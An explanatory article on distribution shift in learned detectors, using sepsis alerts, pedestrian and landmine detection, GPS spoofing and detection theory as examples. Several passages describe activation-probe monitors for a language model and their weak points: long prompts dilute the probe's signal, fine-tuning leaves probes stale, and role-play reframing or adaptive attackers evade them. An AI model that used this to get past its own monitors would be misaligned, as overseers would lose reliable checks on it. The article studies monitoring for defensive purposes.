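# Learned Detectors Under Distribution Shift: How They Fail and What Counts as Adequate Performance

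## What a learned detector does and how its inputs can shift

A learned detector is a trained model that decides whether something is present in its input. Carmakers use them to find pedestrians in camera images, banks to find fraud among card payments, hospitals to find sepsis (organ dysfunction caused by infection) in patient records, and AI companies to find prompts that ask for help with a cyberattack. The target is what the detector is meant to find. An input without the target is benign, even if it shows some other problem. For example, a patient with a broken hip but no sepsis is a benign input to a sepsis detector.

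Developers measure a detector's errors on data they collected before release, but the inputs keep changing afterwards. For example, winter comes, a hospital opens a new ward, users start pasting whole documents into a chat window, or a fraudster learns which purchases draw attention. A distribution shift is any difference between the inputs or labels used to build and test a detector and those that occur in use.

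### From input to alarm

Hundreds of US hospitals run the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial detector built into their record software. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed its second version through 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems. Every 15 minutes, the software reduces a patient's record to features, the numbers the model takes as input. The first version drew these from demographic, radiology, laboratory and medication data, according to *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency*. The model combines the features into one score between 0 and 100. If the score passes a threshold, the software alerts staff, and a nurse or doctor decides whether to act.

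A monitor, meaning a detector that watches another AI system, works the same way. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes monitors that Google DeepMind developed to catch cyberattack requests to its Gemini 2.5 Flash model. Their features are activations, the numbers that a language model computes internally as it processes a prompt. A probe, a small classifier trained on those activations, turns them into a score. If the score is above the threshold, the system can run a safeguard instead of simply continuing its answer. One variant has two thresholds. It lets prompts with low scores through, flags those with high scores, and sends the rest to a second, far more expensive language model, which decides whether to flag them.

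Training sets the scoring function by adjusting the model's parameters until its scores on labelled examples match the labels as closely as possible. People choose the threshold based on how much they mind each kind of mistake. Kramár and colleagues chose theirs by minimising a weighted sum of misses and false alarms on a validation set (examples kept apart from training), with the heaviest weight on false alarms on harmless traffic. With different weights on these errors, the same probe could have flagged different inputs.

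Thresholds also transfer poorly between sites. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Wong and colleagues had to set the threshold at 14 in Michigan, 29 in Oregon, 35 at a Cleveland hospital and 37 in the Atlanta system. Each site had fine-tuned the model on its own past patients, so the scoring functions differed as well as the patients. Still, a hospital in Michigan that copied Atlanta's setting would catch fewer cases than it expected, and the software would not warn it.

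### Counting the errors

Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis, and a detector raises an alarm for 30 of those 50 and for 95 of the other 950.

| Measure | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate (recall, sensitivity, true positive rate) | Share of targets that raise an alarm | 30 of 50, or 60% |
| Miss rate | Share of targets that raise no alarm | 20 of 50, or 40% |
| False alarm rate (false positive rate) | Share of benign inputs that raise an alarm | 95 of 950, or 10% |
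| Precision (positive predictive value) | Share of alarms that are real targets | 30 of 125, or 24% |

The detection rate is calculated only from patients with sepsis, and the false alarm rate only from patients without it. Precision is calculated from both groups, so it depends on how common sepsis is.

A detector's operating point is the pair of rates its threshold produces, here 60% detection and 10% false alarms. Lowering the threshold raises both rates or leaves them unchanged. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* describes a real emergency-department detector that computes a probability from temperature, heart rate, respiratory rate, white blood cell count and arterial pressure. With the alarm set at a probability of 0.05, it caught 76.4% of cases and raised false alarms on 4.7% of the other patients. With the same scoring function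 and a threshold of 0.04, the rates were 79.0% and 5.4%.

Plotting every such pair, with the false alarm rate on the horizontal axis and the detection rate on the vertical axis, gives the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve. The area under the curve, or AUC, is the probability that a random target scores higher than a random benign input. With an AUC of 0.9, a random septic patient scores higher than a random non-septic patient 90% of the time; an AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. AUC doesn't depend on the threshold or on how rare the target is, so a detector can have a high AUC and very low precision. The emergency-department detector had an AUC of 0.953, but at the 0.05 threshold its precision was 5.8%, or about sixteen false alarms for every true detection.

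All of these figures also depend on what counts as one input. A sepsis model scores the same patient dozens of times, and an analyst can measure its performance per hospital stay or per score. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the second Epic model had an AUC of 0.86 and a precision of 14.5% per stay, but an AUC of 0.62 and a precision of about 4% per score. Comparing two detectors' published figures may therefore be meaningless if they use different units.

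### Kinds of shift

Each input *x* has a label *y*, either target or benign. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) defines shift as any change in the joint distribution P(*x*, *y*) between training and use. This distribution equals both P(*y*|*x*)P(*x*) and P(*x*|*y*)P(*y*), and the usual kinds of shift differ in which factor changes.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(*x*), changes, while P(*y*|*x*), the probability of a label given the input, stays the same. A pedestrian at dusk is still a pedestrian, though the pixels differ. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2025) lists lighting, weather and sensor characteristics as the common sources of such change in vision. For a monitor, a change in prompt length can also cause covariate shift. Kramár and colleagues found that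 existing probe designs performed poorly when moved from short prompts to long ones. This is partly because many probes average over all the tokens (word fragments) of a prompt, so a harmful passage in a long document has little effect on the average.

Prevalence shift, which the 2012 taxonomy calls prior probability shift, is a change in P(*y*), the frequency of targets, while targets and benign inputs each look the same as before. For example, a car that leaves the city centre for the motorway meets far fewer pedestrians. *Machine Learning Q and AI* gives the example of a spam filter trained on half spam and half ordinary mail, then used where only 10% of messages are spam. Misuse monitors can face the same shift. In the benchmark of 105,000 prompts that Fomin (2026) assembled for *When Benchmarks Lie*, 47% are malicious, a share that is unlikely in any ordinary chat service.

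Concept shift occurs when the correct label for the same input changes. If a city decides that riders of electric scooters count as pedestrians, the camera images don't change, but some images in which the detector correctly reported no pedestrian become misses. Something similar can happen to a monitor when a developer fine-tunes the language model it monitors. The same prompt then produces different activations, and a pattern that used to indicate a harmful request may indicate something else. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) found that light fine-tuning often made a frozen probe stale. The signal usually survived but had moved away from the direction the probe measured.

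Strictly, that is a mixed case, since the distribution of activations changes along with their meaning. Moreno-Torres and colleagues set mixed cases aside because they then thought them rarer than the others and impossible to solve. That seems too pessimistic, at least for probes, because in some of the 2026 tests realigning the activations repaired the monitor without new labels.

Inputs can also shift because someone is trying to avoid detection. In vision, attackers stick printed patches on objects so that a model misclassifies them. Against a monitor, a user may recast a forbidden request as a role-play. Evasion deserves separate treatment, although an evader's inputs can fit any of the definitions above and Moreno-Torres and colleagues treat an adversary as a cause of shift rather than its own category. Fog occurs regardless of where the detector is weak, but an evader searches for the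 weak spots, so the detector's past average error rate doesn't limit how often the evader can succeed. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their improvements do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the probe.

These types of shift overlap, and their definitions vary. Moreno-Torres and colleagues found a published definition of covariate shift that requires P(*y*|*x*) to change, whereas the common definition requires it to stay the same. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) points out that prevalence shift can also change P(*y*|*x*), and it usually does. For example, a dark upright shape at the roadside is less likely to be a person on a motorway than in a shopping street. If concept shift is defined as any change in P(*y*|*x*), many prevalence shifts therefore count as concept shifts.

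Covariate and prevalence shift also overlap. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) removes the overlap by requiring that covariate shift also change what each class looks like. According to *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023), data alone cannot distinguish the two under that paper's assumptions. Knowledge of causes can help. The 2012 taxonomy reserves prevalence shift for problems in which the label produces the input, as a disease produces symptoms, and covariate shift for problems in which the input determines the label. Naming a shift therefore partly involves a claim about how the data are generated, and that claim can be wrong.

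### Detecting targets under shift, and detecting the shift

People often confuse detecting targets under shift with detecting the shift itself. A pedestrian detector does the first if it still finds pedestrians in fog. A program does the second if it compares this week's images with the training images and reports that they differ. Success at one task does not guarantee success at the other.

*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) sets out the second task in its standard form. The method takes inputs from the original source and a batch of new, unlabelled inputs, compresses both to a few dimensions, and runs a two-sample test, which estimates how surprising the difference would be if both batches came from one distribution. The result describes the batch as a whole. It does not include a detection rate or a false alarm rate, and nobody can compute those directly without labels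 for the new data. Rabanser and colleagues stress that distributions shift constantly in practice and that many of the changes do no damage.

A probe's inputs can shift harmlessly. The same language model produces slightly different activations when a server changes its batch size or numerical precision. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) tested 768 probes across such settings, and for probes applied at the prompt, only 0.076% of individual verdicts changed. A sufficiently sensitive test on the activations could flag this shift even though it has almost no effect on those verdicts.

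Missing a harmful shift is the worse failure. In a pure concept shift P(*x*) does not change, so no test on the inputs alone can detect it, however large the sample. Evasion is hard to detect because the altered inputs may be few. In a rerun of the *Failing Loudly* experiments, *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026) found adversarial changes among the hardest to detect when they affected a small fraction of the data. Much of the work on shift detection does not look for the shifts that alter performance, according to *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025).

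The same confusion arises in out-of-distribution detection, the task of deciding whether a single input comes from outside the training distribution. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened a set of small photographs in three steps, and a classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. Any choice of the step at which the pictures leave the distribution is arbitrary, but whether the classifier labeled a particular picture correctly is a matter of fact. Nor does one settle the other, since the classifier labels some strange pictures correctly and some ordinary ones incorrectly. Guérin and colleagues conclude that a safety check should be judged by the errors it catches.

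Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that the common methods cannot reliably recognise strange inputs either. Those methods measure a classifier's uncertainty, or an input's distance from the training examples in the classifier's internal features. But a classifier trained on cats and dogs may confidently label an airplane as one of them if the airplane has the features that separate cats from dogs. In one demonstration, they trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then used a standard distance score to detect dogs as foreign. The AUC was 0.537, barely better than chance, because training had not rewarded the network for distinguishing dogs from cats.

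### Why held-out scores mislead

The usual evidence that a detector works is its score on held-out data. The developer trains on some of the collected examples and tests on the rest. This guards against a model that has merely memorised its training examples. The score estimates the detector's error on more data from the same source, but data from a new source may differ in any of the ways above.

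Fomin measured how much this can matter for monitors, using 18 datasets of malicious and benign prompts. On held-out prompts from sources that were also in training, a probe had an AUC of 0.997. When he withheld one whole dataset at a time, trained on the others and tested on the missing one, the pooled AUC was 0.912, probably because the probe had partly learned to recognise where a prompt came from. Several of the datasets are entirely malicious or entirely benign, so features that identify one of them also predict the label, and a separate classifier identified a prompt's dataset with 96.6% accuracy. The gap persisted among datasets containing both kinds of prompt, so the one-sided datasets don't explain all of it. Its size ranged from about 1 point of accuracy on one dataset to 25 on another, so subtracting a standard correction from a held-out score would not be reliable.

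Pedestrian detection has the same history. *Generalizable Pedestrian Detection* (2020) found that leading detectors did well on held-out data from the dataset they were trained on but poorly on other datasets. A general-purpose object detector not adapted to pedestrians did much better across datasets than the specialised ones, so the held-out scores were a poor guide even for choosing a detector. The follow-up, *Pedestrian Detection* (2022), reports poor transfer even between two driving datasets that closely resemble each other in camera position, resolution and geography.

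Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 for its first sepsis model. After hospitals deployed it, *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled outside evaluations and found an AUC of 0.65. Differences in patients may not explain the whole gap. Wong and colleagues also mention the model's use of antibiotics as a predictor and the labels evaluators used to assess it.

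Held-out data from the training source is even less useful for evaluating the other task, detecting the shift itself. Because it contains no shift, it can show how often a shift detector gives a false warning but not how often it misses a real change. Rabanser and colleagues included a no-shift case to check for false warnings, and in their main experiments they simulated a variety of shifts to see which ones their tests would detect.

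## How a shift changes misses, false alarms and the value of an alarm

A detector that performs worse on new data than on held-out data may miss more targets or raise more false alarms. Its alarms can also become nearly worthless while both error rates stay the same. We can calculate each effect for an invented detector with simple score distributions.

### A detector with known score distributions

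Suppose the scores of benign inputs follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0, and the scores of targets follow one with mean 3. Both have a standard deviation of 1. The developer accepts false alarms on 1% of benign inputs and so sets the threshold at 2.326, the value that 1% of benign scores exceed. If Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z, then:

- False alarm rate = 1 − Φ(2.326) = 1%
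- Detection rate = 1 − Φ(2.326 − 3) = 75%
- AUC = Φ(3/√2) = 0.983

The √2 appears because the difference between a random target score and a random benign score has a standard deviation of √2.

Now suppose that 1 input in 1,000 is a target. Among 100,000 inputs there are 100 targets, 75 of which raise an alarm, and 99,900 benign inputs, 999 of which do. Precision is 75 out of 1,074, or 7%. The same result comes from a formula for the odds that an alarm is real:

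odds = (detection rate ÷ false alarm rate) × (targets ÷ benign inputs)

The first factor is 75, so an alarm multiplies the odds of a target by 75. The second is 1/999, so even after an alarm the odds are about 1 to 13.

The table shows what happens after four different shifts if nobody touches the threshold.

| Shift | Detection rate | False alarm rate | AUC | Alarms per 100,000 inputs | Precision |
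|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 1.0% | 0.983 | 1,074 | 7.0% |
| Benign mean rises by 0.5 | 75% | 3.4% | 0.961 | 3,464 | 2.2% |
| Both means rise by 0.5 | 88% | 3.4% | 0.983 | 3,477 | 2.5% |
| Target mean falls to 2 | 37% | 1.0% | 0.921 | 1,036 | 3.6% |
| Targets become ten times rarer | 75% | 1.0% | 0.983 | 1,007 | 0.7% |

Precision falls in all four cases, so a drop in precision alone doesn't show which shift has occurred. AUC doesn't change in two of the cases, and the number of alarms barely changes in two.

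### When scores rise

Benign scores rise when harmless inputs start to look more like targets. For example, a pedestrian detector would give higher scores to images of bus stops if a city put life-size advertising figures there. A rise of half a standard deviation more than triples the false alarms, from 999 to 3,389, because the threshold sits far out in the tail of the benign distribution, where a small move changes the area beyond it by a large factor. This factor is larger for detectors tuned to raise fewer false alarms. The same rise would roughly double false alarms with a threshold that allows them on 10% of benign inputs, and multiply them almost by five with one that allows them on 0.1%.

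If target scores rise by the same amount, as they might after a change of camera, the detector catches more targets and still raises the same number of extra false alarms. AUC doesn't change, because it depends only on the order of the scores, and adding a constant to every score preserves that order. This is the easiest of the four shifts to repair once someone notices it, because raising the threshold by 0.5 restores both original rates. However, tracking AUC alone won't reveal the shift.

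The second version of the Epic Sepsis Model behaves in nearly this way across age groups. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* tested it at three hospitals around Boston, with a threshold of 25 for everyone. The AUC was 0.87 for patients under 34 and 0.86 for those aged 34 to 69, though only 54 of the youngest patients' stays involved sepsis, so the AUC for that group could plausibly lie between 0.82 and 0.92. The false alarm rate rose from 0.8% in the younger group to 8.9% in the older one, and the detection rate rose from 35% to 59%, because older patients got higher scores whether or not they had sepsis. A hospital that took over a practice with older patients could therefore see many more false alarms, even if the model still separated patients with sepsis from those without it equally well within each age group. For patients over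 69, the model separated them less well, with an AUC of 0.75, and raised false alarms on 32% of stays without sepsis.

A sudden rise in alarms can be hard to interpret. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the first Epic model's alerts as COVID-19 arrived. They compared the week beginning three weeks before each health system's first case with the week beginning three weeks after it. Daily alerts rose from 953 to 1,363, although the number of patients fell from 10,159 to 6,634. Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and a larger share of them would have triggered alerts anyway. But this can't fully explain the rise, because even if none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, 953 alerts among 6,634 patients would be a rate of 14%, and the actual rate was 21%.

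The additional alerts could have been false alarms or correct, since a severe viral infection can also cause sepsis. Wong, Cao and their co-authors did not measure accuracy, so we can't tell from the counts which they were. They also point out that hospitals had built their responses to these alerts around bacterial sepsis, so even a correct alert might have prompted the wrong response. The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses reported that there were too many.

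### When targets score lower

Fog can lower the scores of pedestrians without affecting those of empty roads. Similarly, a fraudster who learns to imitate ordinary purchases lowers the scores of fraudulent purchases but not those of legitimate ones. In the example, when the target mean falls from 3 to 2, the detection rate drops from 75% to 37%, but the total number of alarms falls only from 1,074 to 1,036. If inputs are independent, the total varies by about 33 between batches of 100,000 by chance, so a fall of 38 would not stand out. The total changes little because 93% of the original alarms were false, and the shift does not affect those.

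Staff who check every alarm would be better placed to notice the change, because they would see confirmed targets fall from 75 to 37. But they would see the same fall if the number of targets had halved. To tell whether the detector is missing targets or there are fewer of them, someone has to look for targets among the inputs that raised no alarm.

In *SULAND_v2*, Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues (2026) trained 35 landmine detectors on photographs of harmless stand-ins for two types of mine, lying on grass and gravel in Italy. They tested the detectors on other Italian images and on images from the United States, which differed in vegetation, slope, camera angle and distance, and in the size and colour of the mines. They set each detector's threshold on Italian validation images and kept it for the American ones, as in the worked example.

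The main measure is mAP@50, or mean average precision. It averages a detector's precision over the detection rates that different thresholds would give, and then over the two types of mine. A detection counts as correct if the area shared by the predicted box and the true box is at least half of the total area they cover. All 35 detectors scored lower on the American images, but the drops varied widely. Four detectors from different design families show the range.

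| Detector | mAP@50, Italy → US | Detection rate, Italy → US | Precision, Italy → US |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv12-Small | 0.908 → 0.470 | 85% → 40% | 92% → 46% |
| RF-DETR-Large | 0.880 → 0.799 | 81% → 68% | 93% → 88% |
| Faster R-CNN (ResNet-101) | 0.865 → 0.746 | 79% → 58% | 90% → 86% |
| D-FINE-XLarge | 0.779 → 0.449 | 76% → 36% | 91% → 98% |

YOLOv12-Small ranked first of the 35 detectors in Italy and 15th in the United States. RF-DETR-Large ranked 18th in Italy and first in the United States, and the Faster R-CNN model went from 23rd to second. A demining organisation that picked the winner of the Italian test would have missed 60% of the American mines, while another detector missed about a third. That detector processes 22 images per second, compared with 401 for YOLOv12-Small. Choosing a bigger model does not remove the need for testing, since D-FINE-XLarge did worse in the United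 States than the smaller D-FINE-Large. Lekhak and Pulakurthi's team suspect that architecture and learned features matter more than size, but their experiments did not isolate the cause.

D-FINE-XLarge comes closest to the shift in the worked example. It missed far more mines in the United States than in Italy, but 98% of its alarms there were correct. Judged by its alarms alone, it would appear to have improved. The mix of test images also raised its precision, because 81% of the American images contain a mine, compared with about 27% of the Italian ones, which left fewer empty scenes where detectors could raise false alarms. A real survey would probably include many more empty images, which would lower precision.

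Some of the original drop came from a labelling mistake. In the first release of the dataset, the class numbers for the two mine types were swapped in the American images, so a detector that identified a mine correctly was marked wrong. Correcting the numbers and rescoring the same predictions raised the average score of five YOLOv8 detectors from 0.101 to 0.350. Lekhak and colleagues then relabelled all the images and retrained the detectors, and the average still fell from 0.875 in Italy to 0.429 in the United States. The benchmark covers only one move between countries, with many conditions changing at once, so the ranking may not hold elsewhere.

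A simulation can change one condition at a time. In *Anticipating the Optimism Gap*, Baweja (2026) simulated interference with satellite navigation: jamming, two kinds of spoofing (counterfeit signals that mislead a receiver about time or position) and multipath, in which signals reach the receiver by reflection. Baweja then weakened the interference in steps, down to a fifth of its original strength, without changing the undisturbed signals that served as benign inputs. This is the same kind of shift as lowering the target mean.

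Each of the 13 detectors used some or all of five measurements, such as the drop in signal strength relative to noise. On average, trained detectors lost 0.013 of AUC when they used all five measurements and 0.033 when they used only one. A group of untrained rules, most of which also used one measurement, lost 0.029. Using more measurements probably helps because a faint disturbance hidden by noise in each measurement may still be detectable when they are combined. A detector trained on one measurement lost exactly as much as the untrained rule based on that measurement, because training only rescaled the measurement and left the order of the scores unchanged.

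These small losses in AUC can correspond to large drops in the detection rate. In the worked example, a fall in target scores that reduces AUC by 0.013 lowers the detection rate from 75% to 63%, and one that reduces AUC by 0.03 lowers it to 52%. The average AUC loss was 0.002 when interference had 80% of its original strength and 0.064 when it had 20%, so a test under a mild shift would have given little warning of the loss under a severe one.

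AUC fell most for the kinds of interference that were easiest to detect before the shift, by 0.030 for position spoofing and 0.029 for multipath. It fell by 0.011 for time spoofing, which was the hardest to detect from the start. This is partly because a detector that is already close to chance has little AUC left to lose, but it is still a good reason not to assume that the highest AUC before a shift will fall the least.

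Baweja also tried to forecast each detector's loss from its scores before the shift. In the simulation, the forecasts explained 47% of the variation in loss among detectors not used to fit the forecasting model. The warning sign was a high AUC combined with heavy overlap between target and benign scores. On real recordings of jamming and spoofing, the forecasts explained only 11% of the variation, and for unfamiliar types of attack they were worse than guessing the average. Such forecasts may help someone decide which detector to test first, but they can't replace the test.

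In the simulation weak interference was hard to detect, but in another set of real recordings it was the strong attack. This set contains genuine GPS signals and counterfeit ones transmitted at increasing power. In one session, four detectors had already poor AUCs of between 0.57 and 0.67 at the lowest power, and fell below 0.5 at the highest. The strong counterfeit looked healthier than the genuine signal, so the detectors scored it as less suspicious. Developers who assume that a more severe problem is easier to detect may therefore test the wrong end of the range.

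### When targets become rarer

If only 1 input in 10,000 is a target, the two error rates of the detector in the worked example stay the same. But 100,000 inputs now contain 10 targets, of which it catches seven or eight, and it still raises 1,000 false alarms. Staff who used to find one real target in every 14 alarms now have to check about 134 to find one. On a test set with equal numbers of targets and benign inputs, the same detector would have a precision of 99%. Precision on a benchmark where about half the prompts are malicious is therefore a poor guide to how precise a language-model monitor will be in ordinary use. Raising the threshold to 3.28 restores the original precision of 7% but cuts detection to 39%.

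By the same formula, alarms should be worth more where targets are common, but this often fails in hospitals because those with more sepsis also have patients who are harder to classify. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine hospitals in which the first Epic model did worse where there was more sepsis, and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. The researchers suggest that sepsis may be hard to distinguish from the other symptoms of very sick patients, which in the worked example would mean that benign scores rise along with the number of targets.

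In the Boston data, sepsis was ten times as common among patients over 69 as among those under 34, at 7.0% against 0.7% of stays. If the detector had had the same error rates for the older group as for the younger, its precision for the older group would have been about 76%. It was actually 13.7%, lower than the younger group's 22.9%.

Precision did not consistently rise with prevalence across the four health systems in the 2026 study by Wong and colleagues. The threshold at each site was set to catch 60% of cases. Among the stays the study counted, sepsis was more than twice as common at the Michigan hospital as at the Cleveland one, but precision was lower in Michigan, at 13% against 20%. The false alarm rate was 17% in Michigan and 4% in Cleveland. Oregon, however, had the most sepsis and the highest precision, 26%. Other things may change along with prevalence, so it isn't safe to predict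 precision at a new site from prevalence alone.

### What happened with the Epic sepsis model

Epic released the first version in 2018. In the best-known test of it, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) examined 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. With the threshold at 6, the model raised an alarm in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the 2,552 stays with sepsis. Those counts imply a false alarm rate of 17%, so an alarm only about doubled the odds of sepsis, whereas an alarm in the worked example multiplies them by 75.

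Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the findings, saying that the researchers had picked a low threshold and that a higher one would reduce false alarms. A higher threshold would do that, but the model would also have caught fewer than the 33% of cases it was already catching, and the AUC does not depend on the threshold.

A stronger objection to attributing the drop entirely to new patients is that Epic and the Michigan team measured different things, as Karandeep Singh, who co-wrote the study, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic used billing codes to decide who had sepsis and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of the US Centers for Disease Control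 and Prevention and removed scores that came after clinicians had acted. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients. The gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures therefore combines the effects of changes in hospital, label and timing.

The timing of the scores used in a test can greatly change a detector's measured accuracy. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports a later study of 77,000 adults treated there. The AUC was 0.87 with scores from the whole hospital stay, 0.62 with only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53, barely better than chance, with only scores from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. The researchers suspect that the model's inputs include traces of clinicians' own suspicions, since patients get cultures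 and antibiotics once someone suspects an infection. If so, a test on complete records gives the model credit for detecting what the staff already know. The patients are the same in all three calculations, but the records available early in a stay, when a warning would be useful, differ from those that produced the high score.

Differences in labels and timing explain only part of the variation in performance. When Wong and colleagues compared the first version with its successor, they applied one definition of sepsis at all four health systems, and the first version's AUC still ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* also found that 99.7% of the variation between sites reflected real differences rather than chance. An average such as the review's pooled AUC of 0.65 is therefore a poor guide to the AUC at any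 particular hospital.

The second version had an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92 in the four systems and beat the first at every site and every threshold. It also seems to depend less on what clinicians already suspect, since its AUC was still between 0.80 and 0.90 when counting only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. Some of the improvement may come from each site's fine-tuning. The AUC also depends on how sepsis is defined. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested a locally trained sepsis model on 198,494 encounters and found that performance varied substantially between three common definitions. It was highest for Sepsis-3, the one used in the four-system study. The two Epic versions can still be compared with each other because they were tested against the same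 definition, but either version's AUC is hard to compare with results from other studies.

Using a detector can change the labels too. Under Sepsis-3 as the four-system study applied it, a patient counts as having sepsis only after clinicians have ordered both a culture and antibiotics. An alarm may prompt those orders and so help produce the label that makes it count as correct, while a case that nobody treats never counts as a miss. The study found that sepsis rates stayed at their historical levels after the new model was introduced, which suggests that the effect was small. But those hospitals had already been using alerts from the first version, so the historical rates may include some of this effect.

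The study's detection rate also leaves out some patients. On Epic's advice, the study ignored scores from the first hour when a patient had no blood count yet, and it excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria within that hour. This removed 30% of sepsis cases at the Michigan hospital. Counting them as misses lowers the detection rate there from 60% to about 42%.

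## Optimal detection and adequate detection

The landmine detector that ranked first of 35 on Italian images ranked 15th on American ones. The best detector therefore depends on where people use it, which developers often can't know in advance. They can look for the optimal detector, the one with the best value of a stated criterion on a stated distribution. Or they can look for an adequate one, which meets a stated requirement in every condition where people will use it, whether or not a better one exists. The two searches can end with different detectors.

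### The best detector for a known distribution

Suppose a developer knows exactly how common each input *x* is among targets, p₁(*x*), and among benign inputs, p₀(*x*). The likelihood ratio compares the two:

L(*x*) = p₁(*x*) ÷ p₀(*x*)

An input with a ratio of 12 is twelve times as common among targets as among benign inputs. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that nobody can do better than to put a threshold on this ratio. Their lemma starts from α, the highest false alarm rate the developer will accept. The detector raises an alarm when

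L(*x*) > λ

and the developer sets λ so that the false alarm rate is exactly α. No other detector with a false alarm rate of α or less has a higher detection rate.

In the proof, the permitted false alarms act like a budget. Raising an alarm on a group of inputs uses some of the budget, in proportion to p₀, and gains detections in proportion to p₁. The ratio p₁/p₀ is the gain per unit of budget, so the developer should begin with the inputs that have the highest ratio and stop when the budget runs out. Any other choice that uses the same budget replaces some of these inputs with others that have a lower ratio, so it gains fewer detections.

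In the last section's worked example, benign scores had a mean of 0 and target scores a mean of 3. The likelihood ratio of a score *s* is then exp(3*s* − 4.5), which rises with the score, so a threshold of 2.326 on the score is the same as a threshold of about 12 on the ratio. At a false alarm rate of 1%, no detector that uses only this score can find more than 75% of the targets.

The lemma leaves the choice of α open. Someone who can put a cost on each kind of mistake can calculate the threshold instead. If π is the share of inputs that are targets, the average cost per input is

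π × cost of a miss × miss rate + (1 − π) × cost of a false alarm × false alarm rate

and the detector with the lowest average cost raises an alarm when

L(*x*) > [(1 − π) × cost of a false alarm] ÷ [π × cost of a miss]

The right-hand side is the Bayes threshold. Fauß, Zoubir and Poor (2021), in *Minimax Robust Detection*, point out that a likelihood ratio test is optimal whether the developer fixes the false alarm rate, minimises the total error or minimises a weighted sum of the two error rates, and that only the threshold differs between these cases.

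The table applies the Bayes threshold to the worked example with different costs and target frequencies.

| Share of targets | Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Threshold on L | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 77% | 1.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50 | 20 | 69% | 0.6% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 49% | 0.1% |

When targets become ten times rarer, the detector that minimizes the total harm from errors catches 49% of them. With its new threshold, the mistakes on 100,000 inputs do as much harm as 634 false alarms, compared with about 1,400 if the developer had left the old threshold in place. The formula doesn't determine whether a 49% detection rate is acceptable to the people the detector is supposed to protect.

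Both results hold only for the quantities the developer supplies. Designing an optimal test requires complete knowledge of the distributions, which people seldom have (Gül, 2026, *From Asymptotic to Finite-Sample Minimax Robust Hypothesis Testing*). If the real distributions differ only moderately from the assumed ones, performance may degrade rapidly (*Robust hypothesis testing with a relative entropy tolerance*, 2007).

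Learned detectors have the same limitation. Their developers rarely know p₁ and p₀, but *CFARnet* (Diskin, Beer and colleagues, 2022) explains that a trained classifier can be understood as an approximation of the optimal Bayes detector. The classifier approximates the detector that is optimal for its training data. More data from the same source improves the approximation, but a different detector may be optimal for next winter's data. If the distribution can take several forms, such as one for each kind of weather, generally no single test is optimal for all of them.

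### The best worst case

Minimax detection deals with several possible distributions by preparing for the worst of them. The developer states a set of distributions that benign inputs might follow and another set for targets. The minimax detector is the one that minimises

the highest cost over all pairs (P₀, P₁) in the two sets

Designing a minimax detector doesn't require specifying how likely each pair of distributions is. Fauß and colleagues explain that the solution is usually still a likelihood ratio test, calculated for the least favourable pair, the two distributions that are hardest to tell apart. A minimax detector can therefore take as little computation to run as an ordinary one.

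Peter Huber (1965), in *A Robust Version of the Probability Ratio Test*, found the classic example. Suppose a car's detector combines 20 independent video frames by multiplying their likelihood ratios. If 19 frames each favour a pedestrian by 2 to 1, their product is about 524,000. One frame spoiled by glare, with a ratio of one in a million, brings the total down to 0.52, and the evidence now slightly favours an empty road. Huber replaced each ratio with

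max(*c*′, min(*c*″, p₁ ÷ p₀))

so that no single observation can count for less than *c*′ or more than *c*″. With limits of 1/10 and 10, the spoiled frame only divides the total by 10, and about 52,000 remains.

Huber proved that this clipped test has the best worst-case performance for certain sets of distributions. In the best-known set, a share 1 − ε of the observations follows the assumed distribution and the remaining share ε can follow any distribution. *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives* (Saha and Ramdas, 2024) extends the approach to classes that may each follow any of many distributions. The extended test keeps its limit on false alarms even if someone arbitrarily corrupts a share ε of the data.

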